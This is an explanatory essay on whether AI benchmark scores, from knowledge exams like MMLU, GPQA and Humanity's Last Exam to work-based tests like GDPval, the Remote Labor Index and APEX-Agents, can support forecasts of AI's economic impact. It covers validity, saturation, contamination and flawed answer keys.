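# Whether AI benchmarks are a sound basis for forecasting economic impact

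## From a test score to an economic forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems on equal terms. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Economists, investors and governments read the scores as evidence of how much work AI will soon do and how that will affect productivity, wages and growth.

AI systems now score near the top of many tests that experts designed to be very hard. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the familiar type of text-only reasoning test obsolete in science, mathematics and coding. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes the effect of AI on aggregate productivity growth as small so far. Either the tests measure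 something other than the ability to do paid work, or that ability takes a long time to show up in economic statistics, or both.

Benchmarks differ in how much they resemble work. A static knowledge benchmark consists of questions with known answers, and the AI system answers them without acting in any environment. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is typical. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, each item consists of an instruction, a question and four possible answers. Such a question might describe a chemical reaction and offer four candidate products. The system picks a letter, and a short program checks it against the key.

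In an agentic task benchmark, an AI system takes many steps with tools to produce a result, which a person or a program then grades. Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes an item from APEX-Agents, a test built on law, consulting and banking. The system receives documents about a customer's data breach, the customer's contract and the text of the GDPR, the European data protection law. It has to work out whether the breach violated the law. A second language model grades the answer against a detailed rubric and deducts a point for omitting a particular clause, for example.

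Most jobs also require what this literature describes as sustained autonomous capability, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period, noticing and correcting errors, with little human help. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), most benchmarking so far has covered narrow tasks such as fixing bugs or writing reports. Epoch AI's polling also suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

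### The chain of inference

A forecaster who begins with a benchmark score and ends with a figure for economic growth relies on a chain of inference:

score → ability → success on real tasks → adoption by firms → output

Suppose a software company sells insurers an AI that drafts claims reports. When a burst pipe floods a kitchen, a human adjuster reads the policy, inspects the damage and writes a report recommending a payment. The company advertises that its AI scored 90% on an exam in insurance practice.

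A high exam score doesn't show that an AI understands insurance if it saw the questions during training or got its answers by eliminating implausible options. Even an AI that does understand insurance may fail on real claims, because claim files, unlike exam questions, don't supply every relevant fact. For example, a file might have blurred photographs, no plumber's invoice, and two different dates for the leak, both given by the policyholder, so someone would have to notice the conflict and make a phone call to resolve it.

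Good drafts do not guarantee adoption either, because the insurer's claims system may be closed to outside software and its files contain private information. These obstacles appear to be common. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated workers using a chatbot on the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, and estimated the time saved on each. Apart from inherent limits such as physical work, the main barriers to further savings were privacy and proprietary systems. Actual use of Anthropic's model Claude was low for 79.4% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Slow adoption may explain that gap, but the simulation, in which language models play the workers, may also overstate the savings, and usage of one company's product is only a partial record. Interviews in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) point towards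 slow adoption. Executives said that most companies have bought AI tools for their staff without working out what to do next.

The last step, from adoption to output, depends on how the work is organised. Suppose an insurance adjuster spends a quarter of the week writing reports, and the insurer allows the AI on half of the files. Suppose also that the AI produces an acceptable draft 60% of the time, and that checking any draft takes a third as long as writing a report from scratch. Because the adjuster must check the bad drafts too, the AI saves 0.60 − 0.33, or about 27%, of writing time on the files where it is allowed. Over the whole week, it saves 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.27, or roughly 3%. A forecaster who multiplied the 90% exam score by the quarter of the week spent writing would have predicted more than 22%. Even the 3% adds nothing to output unless the adjuster uses the time to settle more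 claims, or the insurer settles the same number with fewer staff. Faster reports will not help customers who are waiting for site inspections.

### Validity and extrapolation

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can observe directly (accuracy on the problems in a linear algebra textbook), from a construct, which a tester can only infer (mathematical reasoning). A system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve the textbook problems too, but the same result is much weaker support for a claim of expert-level reasoning. The paper's general rule is that a claim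 needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. A forecast of national output goes very far beyond what a benchmark measures, so it needs a lot of evidence besides the score.

One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same ability agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as closely as benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other. In a subset that mixed several scoring formats, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). This is a reason to distrust a forecast that treats a "reasoning" score as a measure of reasoning in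 particular. The scores could still be meaningful because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, a single general ability might drive performance on all these tests. They also left out tests with more than one turn of interaction, so the finding does not cover agentic benchmarks.

Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble the setting its results are applied to. It matters for the step from ability to success on real tasks, where the claims AI failed because of the missing invoice. Agentic benchmarks usually have higher ecological validity than exams, though *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of freelance projects, criticizes existing agent tests for often relying on simplified environments.

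Predictive validity is the degree to which a test's scores predict an outcome outside the test. It can be checked without examining each step between the score and the outcome. An insurer could score five AI systems on an exam, try them on real claims, and see whether the higher scorers produced more reports that adjusters accepted. If they did, the exam would be useful for choosing a system even if nobody knew which ability it measured. But the outcome has to be the one that matters to the forecast. An exam that predicts accepted reports may not predict hours saved, and neither result would show how many insurers will buy the product.

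Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that benchmark scores support an inference only when combined with additional assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the inference. Even inferring that a system would score about as well on new questions of the same kind requires three assumptions: that the test data are independent of the model, that the questions are independent random samples from one population, and that there are enough of them. For more ambitious inferences, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference exactly, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to fit the evidence.

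Forecasts also rely on extrapolation, which assumes that a measured trend will hold at later dates, for longer tasks or for other kinds of work. This assumption can fail at any step between the test score and the economic forecast. Extrapolating to other kinds of work is especially questionable. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

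Researchers who build benchmarks disagree about why such projections fail. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that if someone had described GPQA to him in 2020, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than had appeared when AI systems were answering about half of it correctly. This looks to him like part of a pattern, in which long, complex work may be inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, replied that a high GPQA score was only ever evidence that a system can answer self-contained questions of that type. He added that the enormous investment in AI is itself an economic effect, and that benchmark progress did foreshadow it. Burnham is right about what the score supports, but a forecaster has to go beyond self-contained questions to say anything about the economy.

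### What distorts a score

Saturation is the state of a benchmark whose top scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates good systems. The ceiling can sit below 100%, since, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, some benchmarks contain many errors. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading systems are equally hard to tell apart but may be stuck well short of what is possible. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the noise to be expected in a test of n questions:

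R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that noise could account for the whole gap. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the formula's use of √n, which treats a test of 400 questions as if it had 20. With scores of 93% and 90% on such a test, the index is 0.89. The usual statistical formula, which divides by n, gives 0.10 for the same scores. When Akhtar and colleagues divided by n instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, but their order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is more robust than the count.

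Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can reflect real mastery of a task. But a saturated test cannot measure further progress, so forecasters may see flat scores even while the technology keeps improving.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates scores and breaks the assumption that test data are independent of the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how this happens. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and some deliberately add test items to the training data. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination, so searching for exact matches misses much of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) that could reproduce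 complete test questions and reference answers missing from their input. Giving no credit for those items lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much contamination can raise scores. A small model trained on about 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% over six benchmarks. When the training set held 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks themselves, the average rose to 53.27%. The contamination was deliberate, so accidental leaks may well have smaller effects. A hidden test set is the obvious defence. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle whether hiding the test set helps.

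The set-up of a test can also distort scores. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its loop of actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores are too low when a set-up draws out less than a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. Infrastructure errors can cause this. Engineers at Anthropic found that such errors were making up to 6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 fail, and most of the errors had nothing to do with the model's ability. Testers can also give models too few resources. On *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) raised scores by giving models more reasoning effort, context and scaffolding.

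Contamination raises scores and under-elicitation lowers them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Errors matter most to a forecaster projecting a trend if they change over time, because a constant error shifts the whole line without changing its slope. There is some reason to expect them to change. Older tests have had more time to leak into training data. Epoch AI also found that outside companies hosting open models ran a newly released model noticeably worse than established ones, which would make the latest point on a trend the most underestimated.

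### An audit of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of how often benchmark developers attend to these problems. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. A language model, first tested on 50 articles that people had labelled, then screened these for relevance and cut the list to 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read those, kept 445 and coded each one on 21 items covering the ability that the benchmark targets, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

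Of the 445 articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, whether or not that evidence was sound. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the others readers cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Two other findings are directly relevant to economic uses: fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting.

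Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark developers. Developers should define the target ability and test it separately from incidental skills, such as producing an answer in a required format. They should choose items that represent the whole range of the task. For example, an exam taken without calculators contains numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on it would not predict success with larger numbers. If developers reuse an older dataset, they should report its weaknesses. They should also check for contamination and hold some items back, report uncertainty, analyse models' errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

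As an illustration, the paper applies the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and finds it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. The paper also notes that models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, a likely sign of contamination. It adds that the step from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" needs a clearer argument.

The audit's percentages are approximate, because only 46 of the articles had two independent reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The audit's coverage matters more for economic forecasting. Bean and colleagues reviewed only conference papers, so they may have missed benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves. Their review period also ends in 2024, before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared.

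## Exams of knowledge: MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Three exams have been the usual measures of what language models know: MMLU (2020), GPQA (2023) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2025). Each uses a fixed set of questions and is harder than the one before it. They are cheap to run and easy to mark. Forecasters are also tempted to use the scores because human exams already help decide who may practise medicine or law.

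### Writing and marking the exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. A researcher shows the model up to five solved examples and then a new question. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability.

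GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores about k + (1 − k)/4, since each question has four options, so GPT-3 did about as well as a candidate who knew a quarter of the answers. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test-takers on the underlying exams where they had data and an educated guess where they didn't. By January 2025 the best models had passed 90%.

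GPQA is smaller and harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions, whose answers should be hard to find through a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average.

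Most published scores are for GPQA-Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The checkers' results on Diamond can't serve as a human baseline, because the questions were selected for their correct answers. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but that was their score on the full GPQA set. New experts would probably score between 65% and 100% on Diamond, so a model that scores 70% has not clearly outperformed experts. GPT-4 scored 38.8% in November 2023. In the leaderboard snapshot that Akhtar and colleagues used for their saturation study, published in February 2026, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, dropped GPQA-Diamond from its main index as saturated.

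HLE came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, who competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors first tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to human reviewers for two rounds of review. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a further set private. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the answer key.

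HLE has no human baseline, and one would be hard to set because the subjects range from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. At launch in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues point out that these scores are low partly by design, since the filter removed most of the questions models could already answer. They thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 40.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the text-only questions. The top score on the public leaderboard at about that time was roughly 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026).

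In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

### What a higher score shows

Much of the rise reflects real improvement. GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. Its MMLU scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26%, about chance, on college chemistry. A model that averages above 90% cannot have many gaps of that size. Intelligent people with a search engine got most GPQA questions wrong, so a model that answers nearly nine in ten correctly has absorbed a lot of specialist science or can reason its way to the answers, and probably both.

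All these questions are closed, however. Someone has already chosen the problem, gathered the relevant facts and made sure that a short answer exists. Phan and colleagues prohibited open-ended questions because software cannot reliably mark them. A chemist at work has to decide which reaction is worth studying, find out what others have tried, run the instruments, and notice when a result looks wrong. An exam question leaves out most of these decisions, and nobody has to act on the answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

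The scores also don't measure how well a model can judge its own uncertainty. A wrong answer and a blank both score zero, though in an office a confident mistake usually does more harm than an admission of ignorance. HLE requires models to state their confidence and reports the typical gap between confidence and accuracy separately. At launch the gap was between 73 and 89 points, and it was still 40 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the tests by Zhai and colleagues. An assistant that is right 40% of the time could be quite useful if it flagged the other 60%, but these models often did not.

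An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four related versions. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across related versions and repeated attempts. Much of that drop is ordinary compounding, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters for work in which one error ruins the whole job.

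### From the bar examination to legal work

Professional exam scores seem to show directly whether a model can do a job. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023. States license people who pass the bar, so it is natural to infer that a model that passes can do the work of a newly licensed lawyer.

Exam scores predict how well people will do a job tolerably well because the abilities an exam tests usually come with others that it doesn't. A law graduate who can apply the law of trespass to an unfamiliar case can normally also telephone a client and remember what the client said last week. Examiners have little reason to test these abilities, since almost every candidate has them. A language model may have the tested ability without the others, so someone has to check the others separately.

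MMLU's law questions show how much of a lawyer's work an exam can leave out. In one, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a hermit's "no salesmen" sign, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The model must choose the option that correctly states whether he can recover damages. A lawyer with this client would first need to establish who buried the charge and how to prove it. She would want to know whether the hermit has any money or insurance, because otherwise winning may be pointless. She would then have to negotiate, file the claim in time and keep the case going for perhaps two years. The bar examination is closer to practice than MMLU, since candidates also write essays and draft documents, but the examiners still supply the facts.

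Critics often object that lawyers do not answer exam questions all day. A defender of exams can reply that no test reproduces a whole job, and that exam scores still correlate with other abilities, including performance on tests built from paid work. This reply has limits, but it is reasonable, and such a correlation would help a law firm choose between models.

But a correlation only puts models in order. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on the bar examination and can complete 2%, 5% and 8% of a firm's cases unaided. The correlation is perfect, yet a partner who assumed that the best model could handle 90% of cases would be wrong by a factor of eleven. Forecasting how much work AI will take over requires measuring the share of work that models can complete. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried something of this kind at Epoch AI, testing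 six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch's work is research rather than law, so this is only indirect evidence about lawyers.

### Wrong keys, leaked questions and wording

HLE's filter made the exam hard, but it probably also raised the share of faulty questions. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the answer key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 questions that models solved and keeps the remaining 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly does not match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

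Reviewers could easily miss such errors, because the organisers did not expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later audited samples of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement does not always mean the answer is wrong, since in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or some other crucial fact, that the others had missed.

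Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so not all 1,143 had a faulty key. After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40.4% to 48.2% overall, and from 19.0% to 48.9% on the questions whose text or answer had changed. These gains may be somewhat too large, because the team used answers from leading models as one sign that a key was wrong, though human experts made the final decisions. Even so, an eight-point rise without any change in the model is a serious problem for anyone reading a trend from HLE.

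GPQA-Diamond filters in the opposite way, keeping only questions on which two experts independently arrived at the official answer. This removed most wrong answer keys, but also some questions that were too hard for the experts. HLE's organisers offered rewards for reports of errors after release and planned an updated version, HLE-Rolling. Mistakes can also enter when software copies an exam. *JFinBench* (2026), which draws on Japanese professional certification exams, reports that human checkers caught early errors in which the software treated a list of conditions as the answer options.

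Leaks were a risk for MMLU from the start because its questions were already on the web. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million samples from various benchmarks. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy. HLE's organisers asked for original questions, removed those that a web search easily answered, and kept a private set to detect models that had overfitted to the public one. *JFinBench* takes its questions from the latest exams, which older models cannot have seen. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private, held-out material in its index to 40% in September 2026 and raised it to 60% in October.

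Scores also depend on how the tester presents the question. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% with solved examples in the prompt and 37.7% without them. Akhtar and colleagues cite work showing that on some multiple-choice benchmarks a model can learn to pick the right option without reading the question. Testers now commonly shuffle the options, and HLE's multiple-choice questions have at least five options. Artificial Analysis also runs a test that moves or rewords the options to see whether the model's answer changes. It runs another version of HLE's multiple-choice questions that lets the model decline to answer. These changes make a score easier to trust, but they may not keep an exam useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 with open answers.

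### Saturated exams and broken trends

Akhtar and colleagues rated nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied as saturated. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. HLE, which has 2,500 questions and an 11.4-point spread among its top models, had a saturation index of only 0.22.

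GPQA-Diamond shows why size matters. The best and fifth-best models in the snapshot scored 87.7% and 82.9%, a gap of 4.8 points. With 198 questions, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.877 × 0.123 + 0.829 × 0.171) / 198] ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily account for it. Comparing the two models question by question would be more precise, but as scores approach the ceiling there are fewer and fewer questions on which they differ.

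A trend line through such scores is misleading in either direction. Suppose successive models score 60%, 80%, 92%, 94% and 94% on an exam with a few faulty questions. A straight line through the first three scores soon passes 100%, which is impossible. A line through the last three suggests that progress has almost stopped, even if it continues outside the exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A multiple-choice exam on which models can gain only a few more points cannot measure that kind of progress.

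Replacing an exam with a harder one gives scores room to rise again but interrupts the record of progress, because no rule converts scores on one into scores on the other. In January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU and below 14% on HLE. HLE's starting scores are also unusual, because its makers chose questions that particular models of late 2024 had failed. A rise from 3% to 40% measures progress on such questions, which may be quite different from progress on a fixed sample of science questions, let alone of work tasks. Statisticians can link two exams through models tested on both, as examination boards do with pupils, but the link is weak here because the models that scored near zero on HLE were already near the top of MMLU.

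The same problem affects indices that combine several benchmarks. On 2 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper Flash line, scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index. After Artificial Analysis changed the tests in October, the best model scored 58. Joining the two figures in one series would wrongly suggest that AI had got worse. Alongside the October revision, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

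Many benchmarks never produce a usable series of results over time. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces figures from a 2022 survey in which only 1,935 of 3,765 language processing and computer vision benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. Even the best-known exams are now dropping out of use. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as "legacy evaluations". The headline charts on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra cover mathematics, interactive puzzles and agentic tasks, but not MMLU, GPQA or HLE.

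## Tests built from paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

Three newer benchmarks require AI systems to produce the spreadsheets, drawings and legal advice that clients and employers pay for, whereas an exam supplies all the facts and accepts a short answer. GDPval covers office work in 44 occupations, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers freelance projects, and APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. These scores are so far apart that at most one could be close to the share of paid work that AI can do.

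### Where the tasks come from

To build OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on things they had produced at work. The AI receives a written request, usually with reference files, and returns a finished document. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, but half of the 1,320 tasks take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

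The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI from finished work. Most of its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold copies of old projects for an average of $41. The AI receives the client's brief and input files, and graders compare its work with the freelancer's. According to *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). Graders must be able to inspect the results in a web browser, so the projects lean towards video, 3D models, graphics, audio and architecture.

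APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert labour. To build it, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers role-played projects for five to ten days, with one person as the customer and others as partners and associates (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). The projects produced 33 "worlds" of emails, spreadsheets and slides, with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by finding the right material in those files, and estimated 1.8 hours per task. When other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 for those tasks.

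### From prompt to verdict

In one GDPval task, the AI plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who must send a prospective client a quote. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns an Excel file. An expert in the same occupation compares this unlabeled file with an unlabeled one that a human professional made, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the original study, each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task. The 74% is the share of wins plus ties, so a quote with errors can still count as a success if the expert judges it at least as good as the human's.

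One RLI client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The client supplied a photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier systems, but a closer look showed crude, rounded prongs around the stone, and a client would not have accepted the work. In the RLI's standard procedure, three evaluators each judge whether the AI's work is unacceptable, as good as the freelancer's, or better, and the majority decides. The RLI's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

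One short APEX-Agents task is to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, to two decimal places. The agent has to take the share price from a valuation model in the files and the diluted earnings per share from a particular set of accounts. If the price were $21.00 and diluted earnings were $0.75 per share, the correct answer would be 28.00. An agent that used basic earnings of $0.76 instead would answer 27.63 and fail. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each answer against a rubric averaging about four criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini's judgments matched those of human experts on 98.5% of 747 such checks.

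| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Office documents | Short written answer | Multimedia files |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | The answer meets every criterion | A client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

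### Why the scores were so far apart

Task length cannot explain the order of the scores, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and GDPval's are more than three times as long.

The marking rules explain part of the difference in scores. On GDPval, a model that does as well as the human professional should score at least 50%, because it wins about as often as it loses and ties count in its favour. APEX-Agents gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion. At its launch the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of attempts but met 39.5% of the criteria on average. Even with partial credit, APEX-Agents would have looked much harder than GDPval. Vidgen and colleagues give no pass rate for the experts who did the 96 tasks, so we don't know how far below human performance a score of 30% is.

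The three benchmarks also selected tasks differently. Contributors to APEX-Agents tried their tasks on leading models and revised them to be harder, much as Humanity's Last Exam discarded questions that models could answer. The RLI left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. GDPval's reviewers screened out tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes, but did not adjust the rest based on how models performed. Low scores on APEX-Agents and the RLI therefore partly reflect a decision to choose tasks that AI did poorly.

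Finally, AI systems are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text, and the RLI consists mostly of projects involving those media. The few projects that AI completed when the RLI launched included sound effects, logos, report writing and an interactive data chart. Typical failures were an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on an AI model, describes GDPval and APEX-Agents as complementary, with GDPval emphasising the quality of the finished product and APEX-Agents emphasising sustained work across many files under strict criteria.

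So the three scores were compatible. In early 2026 an AI system could often write a report that an expert liked as much as a colleague's, but it usually failed to find and combine the right figures from a folder with many files, and it almost never delivered a finished animation.

### Complete briefs and absent colleagues

These tests resemble work much more closely than exams do. The biggest remaining difference is that the AI gets one fixed instruction and hands in one result. Under APEX-Agents' instructions, the agent "cannot ask for help or further clarification". A real account manager selling machines to a hospital would probably call the client to ask how many it needs and when, and might learn that the client has misunderstood the product.

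Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much a complete brief helps by cutting GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Expert graders rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear as they would expect in real life. But somebody has to write such clear briefs, and deciding what to ask for is part of the work that a firm pays for.

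The tests also leave out colleagues and company context. GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The RLI excludes work that requires a team or contact with the client. Brand and Burnham add that none of the tests includes a company's policies, processes or strategy. APEX-Agents comes closest to an ordinary office because its folders contain duplicates and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. However, its builders added these files deliberately, and they may not resemble the clutter in a real company's folders.

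A survey that Mercor ran before building APEX-Agents gives an idea of how much this leaves out. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers who replied spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. They spent the rest on meetings (14%), emails and other communication (14%), administration (11%), learning (9%) and unproductive time (5%). Even the core activities included customer contact and presentations.

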